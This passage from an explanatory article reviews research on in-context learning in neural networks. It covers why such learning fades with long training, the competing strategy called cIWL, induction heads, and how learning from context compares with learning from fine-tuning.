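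Results on other tasks are similar. Bryan Chan and colleagues found that a GRU followed the same general trends as their transformer on artificial data. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), a GRU used context to predict an artificial language about as well as a transformer did. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's LSTMs, however, never learned effectively in context.

Attention is not necessary for in-context learning, but it makes in-context learning much easier to get on a task like Chan's. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, suggest why. State-space models, the family that includes Mamba, compress the past into a summary, as recurrent networks do, whereas attention keeps the earlier items available. Arda and colleagues prove that if a task requires finding an earlier item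 by its content, the state-space models they study need exponentially greater width to match attention. Chan's task requires this kind of search, because the model has to find the characters that match the query. If the position of the relevant item is known, state-space models need less memory than attention. The proof concerns what a network can represent, and a network may still fail to learn a solution that it could represent.

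### The comparison with human learning

Chan and colleagues compare the two kinds of learning with complementary learning systems theory, which co-author James McClelland helped develop in the 1990s. According to the theory, the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns gradually from extensive experience, while the hippocampus, a deeper structure, quickly stores recent associations. Chan and colleagues liken the neocortex to a network's weights and the hippocampus to a transformer's context window.

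Chan and colleagues acknowledge one mismatch in their comparison between in-context learning and the hippocampus. Neuroscientists think the hippocampus stores recent information by changing connections between neurons, which is closer to changing a model's weights than to holding text in a context window. They reply that the two forms of storage can be mathematically equivalent for looking up relevant information. The comparison is a suggestion for future research, and none of their experiments test it.

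Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield have since shown that people respond to the training distribution much as transformers do. On each trial, their 530 participants saw a ring of seven images and seven numbers, with a copy of one of the images in the centre. The correct number was always three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring, but nobody told the participants this rule. They could either discover it or memorize the number for each image.

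After training in which all images were equally common, participants scored 86% on new images, which required the rule, and 7% on a test of memory. After training with α = 4, they scored 17% on new images and 97% on the memory test. Chance was about 10%. The switch from using the rule to relying on memory came near α = 1, as in the transformers. Unlike the transformers, people did better when the more varied examples came early in training. The study measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether the hippocampus plays the role Chan and colleagues proposed.

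## How in-context learning develops, fades and generalizes

Chan and her co-authors stopped training their 2022 models after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), joint first authors Singh and Chan and their colleagues trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning improved, peaked and then faded.

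### Why in-context learning fades

Every training sequence in the 2023 experiments included labelled examples of the character that the model had to identify, so copying a label from the context always worked, yet the model stopped doing it. Its error on the training data kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only that error would not have noticed the change.

The fading, which the researchers call transience, was hard to prevent. Deeper networks also lost in-context learning, as did networks trained on word representations from the Llama language models instead of images. More classes, or a moderately skewed distribution with α = 1, only delayed the decline. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, stopped it for as long as the experiments ran, but those models did little or no in-weights learning. Wider networks, which have more room for both kinds of learning, lost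 in-context learning more slowly, so Singh and colleagues suspected that the two kinds were competing for space.

They saw a practical risk because developers often train small language models for an unusually long time to get the best performance from them. But they did not test a full language model, and nobody had reported the effect in one at the time.

### The strategy that takes over

In 2023 the group described in-weights learning as the replacement for in-context learning when it fades. Singh then led a follow-up that reached a different conclusion. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller, two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled characters and a query. One of the two characters always matched the query, and each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout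 training, so the model could rely on either context or memory.

Suppose that in training character A always has the label 24, B has 25 and C has 30. Changing the context then reveals which strategy a model is using:

| Test sequence | In-context learning | In-weights learning | cIWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 25, B 24, A ? | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| B 24, C 30, A ? | Guess | 24 | 24 |
| B 25, C 30, A ? | Guess | 24 | Guess |

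The top sequence swaps the labels of A and B. In-context learning copies the label that follows the earlier A, which is 25. In-weights learning recalls 24 from training and ignores the context. Context-constrained in-weights learning (cIWL) also uses the stored link between A and 24, but it finds 24 in the context and copies it, even though 24 now follows B. If 24 is missing from the context, cIWL has nothing to copy. Similarly, a host may be unable to recall a guest's name but recognize it on the guest list.

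On sequences with swapped labels, the models first mostly followed the context and later mostly followed their training. They used both strategies between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. By the end, when the right label was paired with the wrong character, the models preferred it to the other label in the context 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the right label was absent from the context, they produced it only 0.08% of the time, which is above the chance level of about 0.008% but shows that they had almost no pure in-weights learning.

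So cIWL, not pure in-weights learning, had replaced in-context learning. The 2023 paper contained early signs of such a mixture but did not identify it as the final strategy. The result may not hold for every network. Pure in-weights learning grew stronger with fewer classes and fewer drawings of each, especially in networks with the extra processing layers found in standard transformers.

### Induction heads

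To find out why in-context learning appears at all if something else replaces it, the researchers looked inside the network. A transformer's attention works through units called heads, several in each layer. Induction heads are the ones most closely associated with in-context learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, illustrates them with the sequence ABCAB, where the next letter should be C. The circuit has two steps:

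1. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, adds to each letter a record of the letter before it. The C now carries the information that it came after a B.
2. At the final B, the induction head looks for something that came after an earlier B, finds the C and copies it.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found that even a small transformer forms several induction heads whose effects add up. The heads appear suddenly because three parts of the circuit, which develop gradually, have to work together.

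*The emergence of sparse attention*, which Nicolas Zucchet led with Chan as an adviser, gives a related reason for the long wait before such a jump. Attention starts out spread evenly, so one relevant item among 512 gets only 1/512 of it, and the network learns little from that item. This also explains why repetition within the context helps. Showing the item four times quadruples its share, which cuts the wait to about a quarter of its original length in the simplest model and, by the fitted trend, to about a third in small transformers.

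### How the two strategies help and hinder each other

In the 2025 experiments, the second-layer heads copied a label from the context to the output for almost all of training, but what the first-layer heads did changed. Early on, they added information about the preceding character to each label, so the second layer could find the label that followed A. Later, the first-layer heads attended to the label itself, and the second layer found the label that training had linked to A.

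Singh and colleagues confirmed this by moving weights between stages of training. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour, except in versions from the very start. Freezing the first layer stopped the shift from one strategy to the other.

Since both strategies use the second layer, learning one can help with the other. The researchers trained a new network on sequences with shuffled labels, which only in-context learning can solve, and it struggled. When they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with cIWL, it learned quickly. That layer might have kept something from an earlier period of in-context learning, so they also tested the second layer of a network trained only on sequences that require cIWL. This layer helped too, but only if they took it after the network had trained on roughly 10 million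 to 32 million sequences. Before that it had not learned enough, and afterwards it was probably too specialized.

Having another way to solve the task can thus make it easier for a network to learn to use its context. But cIWL is not strictly necessary for this. The networks in the 2024 study learned from shuffled labels alone and reached 99.99% accuracy, though with only 50 characters. cIWL can also develop without in-context learning. When the researchers stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous item, in-context learning never appeared, but cIWL developed much as usual.

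The strategies compete in the first layer, whose heads have to attend to different things for each one. Once cIWL had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear even when the researchers switched to sequences that allowed it. In-context learning leads temporarily only because it forms faster. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", borrowing a term from game theory.

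They condensed the explanation into a small mathematical model. Training adjusts four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, to make the loss L as small as possible:

L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁ = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

E₂ = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ is the error of cIWL. The starred letters are the targets. Both errors include b and c, which represent the shared second layer. The list a represents what the first layer contributes to in-context learning, and d represents what it contributes to cIWL. The sign ⊗ means that every number in one list is multiplied by every number in the others, so a strategy works only if all three of its parts are right. The last term, weighted by α, penalizes keeping both a and d.

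In the simulations, a had 20 numbers and d had 160, so in-context learning formed first. Once in-context learning is perfect, E₁ is zero. With μ at 0.1, the first part of the loss is then 0.1 × E₂, which training can still reduce by learning d. As d grows, the last term pushes a towards zero, and in-context learning fades. If μ were zero, perfect in-context learning would already make the first part zero, so d would shrink instead and in-context learning would last.

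The researchers built the model to show fading, so the fading it shows is weak evidence that the model is right. The model also implies that in-context learning should last if it can become as accurate as cIWL, which is a better test. In the usual task, the A in the context and the A in the query are different drawings, which makes them harder to match. When the researchers used the same drawing for both, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network. Repeated words in a text are identical too, which might help keep in-context learning from fading in language models, but the experiments did not test that.

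The shift can also go the other way. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, compare in-weights learning to genetic evolution, which slowly adapts a species to the stable features of its environment. They compare in-context learning to the adjustments an individual makes during its life, which are useful when conditions change and reliable cues signal the change. They varied stability and cue reliability in two tasks, predicting points on a wave and labelling Omniglot characters. Depending on the task, models moved from in-context to in-weights learning or in the opposite direction. Alexander Ku led the work, which Google Research's *Google at ICLR 2026* lists as an accepted paper.

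### Learning from context and from fine-tuning

A developer can give a language model new information by putting it in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on it. Earlier research had found a weakness in fine-tuning called the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the statement that B's mother is A often can't say who A's son is. But models can usually answer such questions when the statement is in the prompt.

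Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on the same material. They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash and made up most of the facts from nonsense words so that the model could not already know them. One of the 100 facts in their simplest dataset was "femp are more dangerous than glon". They then tested whether the model rated "glon are less dangerous than femp" as more likely than "glon are more dangerous than femp".

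Other datasets tested different inferences:

- **Fictional celebrities.** The model learned descriptions that followed a name, such as one of a film director called Daphne Barrington. It then had to pick the right name for a description from four options.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp.
- **A web of knowledge.** The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes".

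For the in-context tests, they put the whole dataset into the prompt, or a random eighth of it if it was very large. For the fine-tuning tests, they trained the model on the dataset and then asked the questions without the dataset in the prompt.

The gap was widest for the celebrities. With the dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong. Guessing would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always chose one of the other celebrities whose names had come after their descriptions in training. Its near-zero score therefore partly reflects a bias towards names it had been trained to produce, not just a failure to learn the reversal. In-context learning also had a clear advantage on syllogisms and a smaller one on the simple nonsense reversals. It was moderately better overall on the web of knowledge, even though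 the prompt held only a fraction of the articles.

Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They asked a language model to write out what followed from the training material, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. Some additions came from a single sentence, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". Others came from reading one document alongside all the rest. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often did better than in-context learning. The extra computing happens once, before anyone uses the model, and the prompt no longer has to contain the dataset.

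But context did not always have an advantage. It helped very little when the training material said only which larger category a category belonged to, and the model had to work out everything else. A smaller version of the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with context than with fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. In preliminary experiments with an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, context worked better when there were few examples, but only fine-tuning kept improving as more were added.

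The reversal curse was also weaker when facts supported one another. On the web of knowledge, ordinary fine-tuning handled reversals better than chance, but worse than in-context learning did. A model that learns "birds include eagles" may also learn that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to connect eagles with birds.

The study covers two sizes of one Gemini model from 2024. Other researchers had found the reversal curse in several models, so the basic contrast probably isn't peculiar to Gemini. However, Lampinen and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length before they answer. Nonsense words may also have affected the results. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, in-context performance dropped considerably, so in-context learning might have a larger advantage with ordinary text.

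### What counts as in-context learning

All these experiments treat in-context learning as an ability that tests can separate from others. Lampinen, Chan, Singh and Murray Shanahan proposed a much wider definition in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), which Lampinen led. They count as in-context learning any case in which a model has learned to use earlier parts of a sequence to better predict later parts.

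The formal version compares an ideal predictor that uses the whole sequence so far with one that uses only the current item and its position. If the first can achieve a lower expected error, the task requires some kind of in-context learning. The second predictor needs the position because a task with the same sequence of answers every time would otherwise seem to require context.

This definition covers following instructions, playing a role and continuing a series of measurements. It also covers basic grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. In the sentence "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the word "chases" alone doesn't determine whether the next word should be "feed" or "feeds", but the earlier word "boys" shows that the verb must be plural. Using this context reduces the prediction error, so subject-verb agreement counts as in-context learning. Very simple neural networks could already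 do it in 1991.

A narrower definition would require the model to infer a relation from examples and apply it to a new case. For example, given "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", the model should translate "goodbye". Chan's group tested something close to this in 2022. Unlike the wide definition, the narrower one separates learning new labels from the context from handling agreement. The recurrent networks in those experiments never did the first, but such networks can do the second. The wide definition would also include cIWL, because the label in the context improves the prediction, so researchers would need another name for the ability that faded.

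Lampinen and colleagues anticipate the objection that their definition makes the term meaningless. They reply that a model clearly learns something if it reads a definition of a new word and then uses the word correctly, and that keeping track of which new character in a story owns which pet is only a small step further. This argument is persuasive when the facts are new, as they specify, but less so for grammatical agreement, where the model only has to notice whether a familiar noun is singular or plural.

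Their stronger argument is that simple and advanced uses of context may share mechanisms, so researchers who study only one could misunderstand both. The 2025 finding that in-context learning and cIWL share a layer supports this. But the two strategies still gave opposite answers when the labels were swapped, even though they share a layer.

Lampinen and colleagues also recommend measuring how far each kind of in-context learning generalizes. One test could check whether a model can learn the same task from examples, instructions or a picture. Another could check whether a model that learned a function from whole numbers can apply it to fractions or explain it in words. A model that only handles grammatical agreement would fail such tests, so the tests recover much of the distinction lost under the wide definition.
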